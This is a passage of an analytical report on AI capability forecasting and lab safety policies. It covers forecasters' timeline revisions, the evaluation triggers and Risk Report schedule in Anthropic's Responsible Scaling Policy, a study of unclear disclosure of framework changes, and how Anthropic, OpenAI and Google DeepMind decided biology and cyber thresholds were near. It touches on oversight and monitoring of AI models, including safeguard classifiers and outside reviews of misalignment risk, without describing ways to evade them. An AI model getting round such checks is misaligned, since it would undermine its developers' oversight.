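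The forecasters also changed what their dates mean. Earlier posts had been unclear about whether the dates allowed for a slowdown imposed by governments, and the forecasters had made different assumptions about this. From then on, all dates assumed that AI develops as fast as technology permits, which excludes the effect of anything a government might do. A government that compared dates across the three updates would have been comparing answers to two different questions.

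The missed deadline did little harm here because the forecasts barely changed. But the people building the forecast were also writing everything else, and a company's safety team would face the same competition for time before every product launch.

### Changing one's mind twice

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has published estimates for fixed dates, so his revisions are easier to compare. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He lowered this to about 15% in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) because the large jump he had thought plausible for 2025 had not happened. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell from 50% to 45%.

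By spring 2026 he had reversed course. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives just under 30% by the end of 2028 for a milestone weaker than full automation, and a footnote puts full automation at perhaps 26%. Several models in a row had exceeded his expectations. He had also expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long as METR's figures when the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas, but it handled tasks around 20 times as long.

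Greenblatt lowered his forecast from 25% to 15% and then raised it to 26%. He ended up almost where he started, but by Augenblick and Rabin's measure he did not overreact. His squared revisions add up to 0.10² + 0.11² = 0.022, while a forecast that starts at 25% should accumulate 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.188 by the time the question resolves. His revisions therefore made up 12% of the expected total in the first 30% of the period. This test proves very little when applied to one forecast, but nothing in his record suggests that he moves too much.

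He did report that his views moved "a moderate amount" within a single week just because he thought about them more. An institution that acts when a probability passes a fixed level would want to know how large such shifts are, or it may start a safeguard and then cancel it because of noise in the forecast.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the year-end 50% time horizon was 24 hours. Within two months, she guessed in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the true figure would exceed 100 hours if anyone could measure it. Her January percentiles fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which would put the chance of exceeding 100 hours at only about 1%.

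A rational forecast of 1% can rise to 50% at most one time in 50, because otherwise its average future value would be above 1%. Either something very unlikely happened or, more likely, Cotra's January range was too narrow. The mistake would then be the original range, and Cotra was right to react quickly.

But Cotra still thought her earlier forecast of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 was about right. She reasoned that research also takes judgment and creativity, where AI had improved less.

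In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) used two AI models to help score ten other forecasts from January. In each of five fields, Cotra had given AI an 80% chance of completing one task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of completing a harder one. Those probabilities imply about five successes by the end of the year, and about three by mid-August if successes arrive evenly. By a generous count, AI had completed four. It had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, beaten a Pokémon game, probably written a passable visual novel, and met the spirit of the task of producing publishable mathematics. It was still far from completing another of the tasks, planning a wedding.

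Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted, but she did not automatically raise the forecasts of more extreme events, because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. It is sensible to limit how much one result changes other forecasts in this way. A company that sees AI master a coding benchmark earlier than expected should revise its forecast of automated hacking more than its forecast of laboratory work.

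### Slow, noisy or sound?

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares many such revisions. Most well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, and several moved them later during 2025. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier again. The author notes that good Bayesians should not be able to predict the direction of their next update, but admits to feeling able to predict it anyway.

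In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to shorten his forecast when he returned to the question in one to three months. He later did. Taken literally, this breaks the martingale rule, because he already expected a shorter forecast and could have published it at once. He may have had no way to explain a change that rested on private information. Still, a reader making a decision in January would have been better off with the forecast he expected to reach.

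These forecasters reversed direction within months, which counts against the idea that they are simply slow to update. A slow forecaster would take several steps in the same direction. Their agreement doesn't show much, because they read the same METR results and react to the same model releases. If a dozen of them revise after one chart changes, their revisions give an institution no evidence beyond that chart.

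The evidence that forecasters update too slowly is stronger for panels. In 2022 and again in 2025, experts and superforecasters gave too little weight to fast progress on benchmarks, and in 2026 the median expert still seemed to expect a return to the older trend. Some of this apparent slowness comes from the bias of early results, but that bias doesn't affect the tournament's fixed-date questions. When a panel's membership changes, new members may also fail to learn from its earlier misses unless someone shows them the scores.

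### Deciding in advance how to update

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by saying beforehand how a result would change their minds. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2025 with 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes the pilot. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

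Participants gave a probability, and then a separate one for each of several imagined test results:

| | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

That one result would shrink the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5. But both groups said that a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would barely change their forecasts, because many already expected it by 2027. The exercise therefore shows which test is worth funding before anyone builds it.

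A forecast that would rise after one result has to fall after the other. Suppose that a superforecaster with these median views gives the month-long result a 30% chance:

8% = 0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × x, so x ≈ 4%

If the deadline passes without the result, the forecast should drop to about 4%. Writing down both numbers stops a team from acting on good news but ignoring a missed deadline.

This prepares a revision before the event that triggers it. A company could decide today to start work on a safeguard when its forecast reaches 15%, and record that a success on month-long projects would raise its forecast from 8% to 18%. When the result arrives, the revision is already done, and staff can't argue against it under pressure from a launch. Preparing the revision also removes the delay of a full reassessment, which offset part of the trigger's advantage in the earlier model of triggered schedules.

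One condition covers only a small part of what could happen, though. In the example, the expected squared change from this test is about 0.004, which is about 6% of the forecast's expected lifetime movement of 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.074. The company would need many such conditions, plus an ordinary review for events nobody had imagined.

Researchers cannot score most conditional forecasts, because the condition has to come true first. The pilot was also very small, and METR warns that some of its averages are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Some disagreements would remain even with test results. The superforecasters gave every extreme social outcome in the survey a probability below 0.5%, while the experts gave each one a probability above 18%, and their forecasts did not converge even when they assumed that progress was three or ten times as fast.

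LEAP has since asked conditional questions on a larger scale. In its ninth survey, the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2050 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. The tenth survey, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, applied the same approach to benefits such as longer lives. These scenarios are useful for planning but make poor triggers, because "rapid progress" describes the whole state of AI in 2030, which nobody can observe on a particular day. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions among their remaining challenges.

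### Insiders, experts and generalists

The 2022 tournament is the main scored comparison between kinds of forecasters. Experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, though experts were more accurate on AI. Both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public. The tournament did not assess people who work at AI companies as a separate group.

Since then, the order has partly reversed, and superforecasters now expect some AI milestones sooner than experts do. LEAP's median superforecaster expects the 8-hour time horizon in 2028, two years before the median expert. The panel defines artificial general intelligence as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Assuming it arrives this century, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The median expert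 thinks an arrival this century is 80% likely, and without that assumption the experts' even-odds date would be nearer 2057. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so they show only that the disagreement between the groups has shrunk and changed direction.

Company insiders and outsiders also disagree, and the disagreement has not yet been resolved. The AI Futures Project observed in December 2025 that people building AI tend to expect artificial general intelligence sooner than others do, with Anthropic and OpenAI the most extreme, at around 2027 or 2028. Combined forecasts from two public platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, gave an even chance of it arriving by 2030. Staff may know about unreleased models, but they also chose to work at an AI company, and many stand to gain from its success.

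A company that surveys its staff would also have to ask for probabilities. If every employee thought a breakthrough by 2030 was 55% likely, a yes-or-no survey could show 100% of them expecting it, and nobody could use that share to score their forecasts.

Insiders' impressions already affect public forecasts. The AI Futures Project's simple model assumes that coding uplift minus one doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20 times. Reaching that level takes 21 months from Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 times today, 13 months from the 4 times that Anthropic's employees reported in an internal survey, and 33 months from the 1.2 times at the top of the range in a METR study. METR believes its study understated the effect, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. METR also suspects that Anthropic's employees overestimate the effect.

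Knowing about such errors seems to make people more careful. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The workers estimated a factor of 2 for March 2026 and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, possibly because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI increases their productivity.

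## The update schedules written into lab safety policies

The forecasters in the previous section are not bound to update by any date, but AI developers have written rules for themselves. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, most since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. In the first versions, several companies set numerical rules for when they would test again, but they have since removed most of those numbers.

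### Multiples of computing power

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework (December 2023), OpenAI planned to rerun its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic set its threshold at a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at a sixfold increase, and both added a three-month limit between evaluations to catch improvements from fine-tuning. Naver set its threshold at a sixfold increase in performance rather than effective compute.

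If effective compute grows steadily, the three-month limit is nearly always reached before the compute multiple. Effective compute would have to grow more than 256-fold a year (4⁴) to reach a fourfold trigger within three months, compared with ninefold in Anthropic's example. The compute multiples mattered mainly when a single training run produced a big jump.

Anthropic soon found the three-month interval too short. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, the company admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It said the extra days had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. That complaint is reasonable,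 since a rushed test may miss the change it is meant to detect.

The same review describes a more important shortfall. Under the first version, tests were supposed to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the threshold even after a further sixfold increase in effective compute. That buffer was about right for the company in the earlier example, which assesses every three months and has to look 10 months ahead. At ninefold yearly growth, effective compute rises by 9^(10/12) = 6.2 times in 10 months. If the company assessed every six months, it would have to look 13 months ahead, and effective compute would grow 10.8-fold in that time.

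When Anthropic doubled the interval, it needed a larger buffer, but it removed the number instead. It explained that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict any buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, which it considered good enough while capabilities improved smoothly. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

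None of the four companies' multiples appears in their latest frameworks. The table draws largely on *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced how developers changed their frameworks from one version to the next. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table shows changes to thresholds or to the consequences of reaching them, not to test dates.

| Developer | Latest version | Earlier rule | What replaced it |
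|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Assess after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning | Publish a Risk Report every 3–6 months, plus extra analyses of some models |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Evaluate after each doubling of effective compute | Evaluate before releases that could plausibly reach a threshold |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Threshold for AI research: progress speeds up substantially, e.g. to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Progress speeds up substantially "from historical rates" (version 3.0) |
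| Meta | 2, April 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Naver | 2.0, July 2026 | Assess quarterly, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Assess the impact before launch and evaluate again afterwards |
| xAI | June 2026 | Deploy only if the model is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, an honesty test | Judge each risk against qualitative criteria, with a margin of security |

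The compute multiples are the easiest of these numbers to give up, because compute doesn't measure the improvements developers make after initial training. But a company that drops such a trigger needs another way to catch those improvements. Anthropic's calendar limit was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning. Zhu points to a footnote in OpenAI's second version, under which models fine-tuned or distilled (trained to imitate a larger model) from one below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

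Where a framework gives no maximum interval, the reporting deadlines in the EU's code and California's Senate Bill 53 may still apply.

### Rules that asked for a forecast

Some early frameworks went beyond testing. OpenAI's beta framework made the company's Preparedness team responsible for forecasting changes in risk, because stronger security and other safeguards take time to build. Google DeepMind planned "early warning" tests, with alert levels meant to flag when a model might reach a threshold before the next round of tests.

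Anthropic came closest to requiring forecasts. Version 2 of its policy dropped the sixfold buffer and instead required staff to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's capabilities and its performance on the same tasks. The estimates had to cover the period until the next expected round of comprehensive testing.

They could have used the estimates to judge whether a model might cross a threshold between tests, but not to decide when to start building, because the estimates covered about six months and the look-ahead in the example is 13 months. The estimates were also informal, so nobody had to write down a probability that a reviewer could later score.

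Version 3.4 contains no such duty. Each Risk Report must have a forward-looking part, but it covers plans for monitoring and reducing risks, not predictions about models. The policy's definitions do rely on forecasts. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if it observes "or expects" a doubling in the pace of progress, and some of its promises apply when it "will imminently develop" a highly capable model.

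In November 2026, Anthropic concluded from what it expected of future models, not from what it had observed in current ones, that it had met the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing in which the company gave this reason. A forecast can therefore have formal consequences at Anthropic, but the policy has no rules on how far ahead forecasts should extend, who makes them or how anyone checks them.

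Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. In version 2.0 of its framework, a model crossed the threshold for accelerating AI research if it "can or has been used" to speed up progress substantially. Zhu shows that version 3.0 kept only "has been used", so a model with the ability no longer crosses the threshold until someone has used it that way. If a safeguard takes six months to put in place, that is late to start work on it.

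GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised, in the first version of its policy, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic softened the promise in 2024 and dropped the unilateral pause in February 2026. The 2026 rewrite also removed the company's duty to forecast, even though a company that does not plan to pause needs earlier warning that it is approaching the next level.

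Another document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, fills part of the gap by setting public goals for security, alignment and safeguards. If a company starts work on a safeguard early enough, it can rely on a less precise forecast of when the safeguard will be needed. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the goals, including the launch of ambitious security research projects. But the goals are not hard commitments, and a company still has to guess which safeguards it will need first.

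### Anthropic's Risk Report cycle

The main schedule in version 3 governs publication. Anthropic still evaluates its models, but the policy no longer fixes how much growth in compute sets off a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic sets out the cycle as follows:

1. The company picks a coverage date. The report covers every model that is public on that date.
2. It adds internal models that it has determined could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. Any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts automatically.
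3. It publishes the report no more than 30 days after the coverage date.
4. It publishes the next one three to six months later, whether or not it has released a new model.
5. If it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.
6. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than all those it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

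The 30-day limit applies only on the day of publication. With six months between reports, the latest one can describe models as they stood up to seven months earlier. At ninefold yearly growth, effective compute would rise 3.6-fold in that time. The extra analyses are supposed to cover the gap, but whether they do depends heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted, and the policy does not define it with a number.

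The company compares each new model with models whose risks it has publicly analysed, not with the previous model, so small improvements can't go unanalysed indefinitely. If five models in a row are each 20% better than the last by some measure and none gets an analysis, the fifth is about 2.5 times as good as the last analysed model (1.2⁵), and it's hard to deny that the improvement is significant.

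For internal models, the 30-day deadline starts when the company determines that the risk is significantly greater, not when staff begin to use the model. If the determination takes two months, the public analysis may not appear until three months after the model went into use. A company can finish its analysis of a chatbot before releasing it to the public, but the risk from automated AI research begins with use inside the company, where the policy sets no limit on how long the determination may take.

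Version 3.4 introduced the coverage date. Before that, a report was supposed to describe the situation at publication, so staff might have to add new developments at the last minute. Anthropic says the change will make it easier to produce thorough reports that stay useful for several months. It made the same choice in 2024, when it accepted slightly less current assessments in order to make them better.

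Anthropic followed this cycle with its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, and the next report is due by February 2027 under the six-month limit. The company has not replaced the rules since. Its policy page, updated on December 2, still lists version 3.4 as the latest (Anthropic, 2026).

### Why the company changed its approach

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, since the total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if one company pauses while others go ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

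It therefore separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead.

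Anthropic's other reason is that rules fixed in advance become outdated. The company writes that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It found lists of required controls too rigid and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It concedes that this approach has a drawback, because developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

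The objection to the rewrite is that it replaced commitments with flexibility. An outsider can show that a company missed a three-month deadline, but would struggle to show that it misjudged whether a model was "significantly" more capable. By Zhu's count, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of the 60 existing commitments that it materially changed in version 3.0. The company also added 26 new ones.

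The collective action argument explains why a company might refuse to promise a pause, but not why Anthropic also dropped two rules that would have put it at almost no disadvantage in a race. One was a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and the other was a duty to estimate how models would change before the next tests. Writing down a forecast gives competitors no advantage, and Anthropic could have kept both rules without changing anything else in version 3.

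However, the old rules were less firm than they looked, because nobody outside the company could measure effective compute to check the fourfold trigger. It is easier to check whether the company publishes a report at least every six months. The report must also state the remaining risk in absolute terms, even if other developers' models are just as dangerous.

Anthropic has also revised the thresholds themselves, changing the definition for automated AI research in April and July 2026 and the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. It says the research threshold has been hard to put into practice. Each revision may have improved the definition, but a March forecast of when the company would cross either threshold used a different definition from the one in force by August. Anyone who forecasts these determinations should record which version of the policy they are using and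 restate their forecast when it changes.

### Who decides

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other staff then look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

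After they have approved a report, they share it and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers over the company. Normally the board and the trust are only informed, but they must explicitly approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger because other developers' models exist anyway. The stricter check is sensible here because this argument could justify almost any release in a crowded market.

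This makes specific people responsible for the risk assessment, but it doesn't separate estimators from policymakers as US intelligence did. The chief executive is responsible for both the business and the judgment that its risks are acceptable. The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and approves decisions under it. Nobody is named as responsible for a capability forecast.

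At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Outside review of the report's conclusions is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, which it can do at any time, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. If outsiders think a model has crossed the threshold and Anthropic disagrees, that disagreement alone does not trigger a review.

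The review also comes after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It hopes to move this review ahead of the board's, and may later require that.

The company went beyond the minimum by inviting reviews of its August 2026 report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risks were low but found it plausible that models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such published disagreement resembles the dissenting footnotes in US intelligence estimates. But the review covered models as of July 15 and came out 16 weeks later, on November 5. At ninefold yearly growth, effective compute would have roughly doubled in that time.

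The terms of review have varied too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers had agreed to the review before the company announced new terms for evaluators, and they expected future reviews to run differently. When a review is compulsory, the policy lets reviewers publish anything that is not confidential, including criticism of the company.

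Other developers also leave the final decision inside the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's safety policy used to name three councils that could review the company's response when a model reached an alert level. According to Zhu, version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for outsiders to know whom to hold responsible.

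### How openly companies change their rules

Only Zhu has systematically measured how such frameworks change over time. The study covers 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers and traces 710 commitments, which range from "we must" to "we may". A change counts as material if it alters, for example, a commitment's scope, trigger or strength, or who is responsible for it. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

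For eight of the pairs, the company had published an account. Those revisions contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's account disclosed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its general subject, but not how it changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing specific | 118 | 30% |

The study's headline figure, that companies did not clearly disclose 64% of changes, combines the last two rows. The figure fell to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments.

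Among existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments. With those and the strengthened commitments counted together, about 250 changes added something and 230 took something away, so the frameworks are not simply shrinking. But the totals are a poor measure of whether the companies are safer, because a new promise to publish a report does not make up for a lost promise to pause.

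Companies failed to clearly disclose 70% of the changes that weakened their policies and 52% of those that strengthened them. If a vague mention of the subject counts as disclosure, those figures fall to 33% and 30%. So companies usually mentioned the subject in both cases, but were less clear about the direction of the change when they loosened a rule. Zhu does not infer intent. The staff who write a change log may be keener to describe the new things they have built.

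Rules on triggers and thresholds changed 69 times, and for 60 of these changes the company had published an account. It stated the direction in 24 cases, mentioned only the subject in 25 and disclosed nothing specific in 11. Several of the unclear changes would matter to someone relying on the schedule:

- Anthropic announced that it would publish a report every three to six months, but not that it had dropped the fourfold compute trigger.
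- Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions when it removed the example of a doubled rate of progress.
- Microsoft moved reviews of its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, and described this as adjusting the timing to match its legal obligations.

Microsoft's change shows how a legal minimum can weaken a voluntary standard. If the law requires a review at least once a year, a company that reviews twice a year has an easy reason to review less often.

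Some changes came without a new version number, as when Meta replaced its framework file in March 2025. The edit narrowed the framework's scope from models that matched or exceeded the most capable existing ones to only those that exceeded them. Anyone relying on the old file would have expected Meta to assess some models that it no longer had to.

The clearest remedy is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, though not for the move to version 3.0, its largest. Zhu found that the redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 marked all five material changes, while the company's written summaries of the same revision omitted one and were unclear about another. California has required companies to justify material changes since January 2026, but the rate of unclear disclosure was 60% before that and 67% after. There were too few revisions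 in either period to show the law's effect, but the rates give no sign of improvement.

The study has serious limits. Its author was the only person who coded the changes, and also designed the coding rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, and Claude models also carried out the checks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study and accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. Nothing suggests that the models' coding favoured Anthropic, since leaving the company out lowers the share of weakened commitments to 67%.

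The models' ratings mostly agreed on whether a change was material, but much less on how clearly a company had disclosed it. For two models, agreement on clarity fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. On a sample of changes, however, their ratings put the share of unclear disclosures at 52% and 55%, close to the 58% under the study's own coding. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the finding that about half or more of the changes were unclearly disclosed is more reliable.

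The 64% also excludes all the redlined revisions and four xAI revisions with no account, so it isn't an industry average. Zhu doesn't compare it with other regulated fields, so it's unclear whether it is unusually high.

These changes also make assessments of the frameworks go out of date. The most thorough assessment, by Lily Stelling and colleagues in December 2025, scored twelve developers against 65 criteria. By July 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI had all published new versions. Half of the grades therefore applied to rules that the companies had since replaced.

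## How labs have decided that a threshold was near or crossed

Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about three decisions to show how they act when a model comes close to a threshold. Most of the evidence is in their announcements and their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Google DeepMind has reported reaching an alert level below a threshold. In the table, warning time is the time between the company's first public statement that a crossing was near and the day it applied stronger safeguards.

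| Case | Advance warning | Decision | Main evidence | Safeguards | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Feb 24, 2025 | May 22, 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Better results on stand-in tasks; some outside testers saw a qualitative change | Filters against help with bioweapons; tighter security | 87 days |
| OpenAI, biology | Feb 25, 2025; clearest on June 18 | July 17, 2025 (ChatGPT agent) | Small gains over models already near the threshold | Refusal training, monitoring, blocked answers | 142 days (29 from June 18) |
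| OpenAI, cyberattacks | Nov 2025; again on Dec 10 | Feb 5, 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Steep rise in hacking-test scores during 2025 | Monitoring, vetted access to advanced abilities | About 11 weeks (57 days from Dec 10) |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | No crossing found at the time | Hacking tests | More frequent tests, faster work on safeguards | None to measure |

### Anthropic acts before it is sure

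In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its baseline safeguards. It had tested six versions of the model during training and reported the highest score of any version to the decision-makers. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* concludes that the model was far enough below the threshold for helping people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the model had given some help to participants in trials with stand-in tasks, and Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of stronger protections against misuse and theft.

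After that launch, the company decided to give its next most advanced model these protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and expected to improve them through use. The company therefore based its decision on a forecast, before the final tests of Claude Opus 4.

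In those tests, Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tasks. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecasting post, reports that in a trial of planning how to acquire bioweapons, people with access to Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it. Anthropic's risk threshold was 5 times. The post notes that the group without the model scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean scoring 125%. If 100% was the maximum, no model could have reached the threshold.

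Anthropic released Opus 4 without determining whether it had crossed the threshold. The company added separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. It also put in place more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model, so a thief would take longer to copy such a large file and staff would have more time to notice.

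The company observed that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. The earlier look-ahead calculation allowed one month for testing. That may be too short near a threshold, so a company that waits for a firm answer needs to start even earlier.

Anthropic described applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution that its policy allowed. But in the same announcement, it said it had to apply the higher standard if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. Read literally, that rule made ASL-3 compulsory for Opus 4, whose status was unclear. Such a rule protects the public during testing, because the safeguards stay in place until the lab determines that the model is far enough below the threshold, however long that takes.

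Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve them.

### How small gains added up at OpenAI

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for deep research, a tool that investigates questions online, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected them to cross that threshold "in the near future". It repeated the warning in April. By June, it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach "High", its name for this level of ability.

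A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains no single result that forced the decision:

- On 350 questions about fixing virology experiments, the model did no better than its predecessors, though all of them beat the human average of 40%.
- On errors in laboratory protocols, it scored higher than earlier models but below the median expert's 42%.
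- On practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, every model beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and none reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.
- On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

The last result overstates the gain. The testers had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so a different model of equal ability would probably have done better than o3 on them too. They had also picked questions that suited a model good at searching.

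Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the system that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI acted because it believed that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor, could together take a model across the threshold. Anthropic guards against overlooking small gains that add up with its rule of comparing each new model with those it has already analysed, not just with the latest one.

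OpenAI had rolled out early versions of its safeguards before July, with models such as o3, and Anthropic had made "significant progress" towards ASL-3 by the time of its February warning. Both companies therefore had more time to prepare than the public dates suggest. OpenAI's June announcement also called for better screening of synthetic DNA orders and better detection of new pathogens. The other organisations that would have to provide these had only the 29 days between the announcement and the release of the first model that OpenAI treated as High.

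### A steeper rise in hacking scores

OpenAI's cyber warning followed a much larger change. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76% in November.

OpenAI judged that the November model was still below the High threshold in cybersecurity but expected models to cross it soon. In December, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported this as a warning that upcoming models were "likely" to do so. The two wordings differ in meaning, because a company may sensibly prepare for something it considers unlikely.

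The next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had significantly stronger cyber abilities, but OpenAI again placed it below High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity.

The company's statements differed on how firm that decision was. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described it as a precaution in its announcement and said there was no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was the first model that "hits 'high'". A forecast that a model would cross the threshold by March would have been correct by Altman's account but unresolved by the announcement.

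### Google DeepMind's alert levels

In its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert level for cyberattacks but not the threshold itself. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

An alert level has an advantage over a sentence in a system card, because the company chooses it before seeing the result and can attach a response to it. But it has to be far enough below the threshold to be triggered first. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose by 49 points in three months. At that pace, scores would cover a 20-point gap between the alert level and the threshold in about five weeks. A company that tested only its major releases could easily see no alert in one test and a crossed threshold in the next.

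### Why the warnings are hard to score

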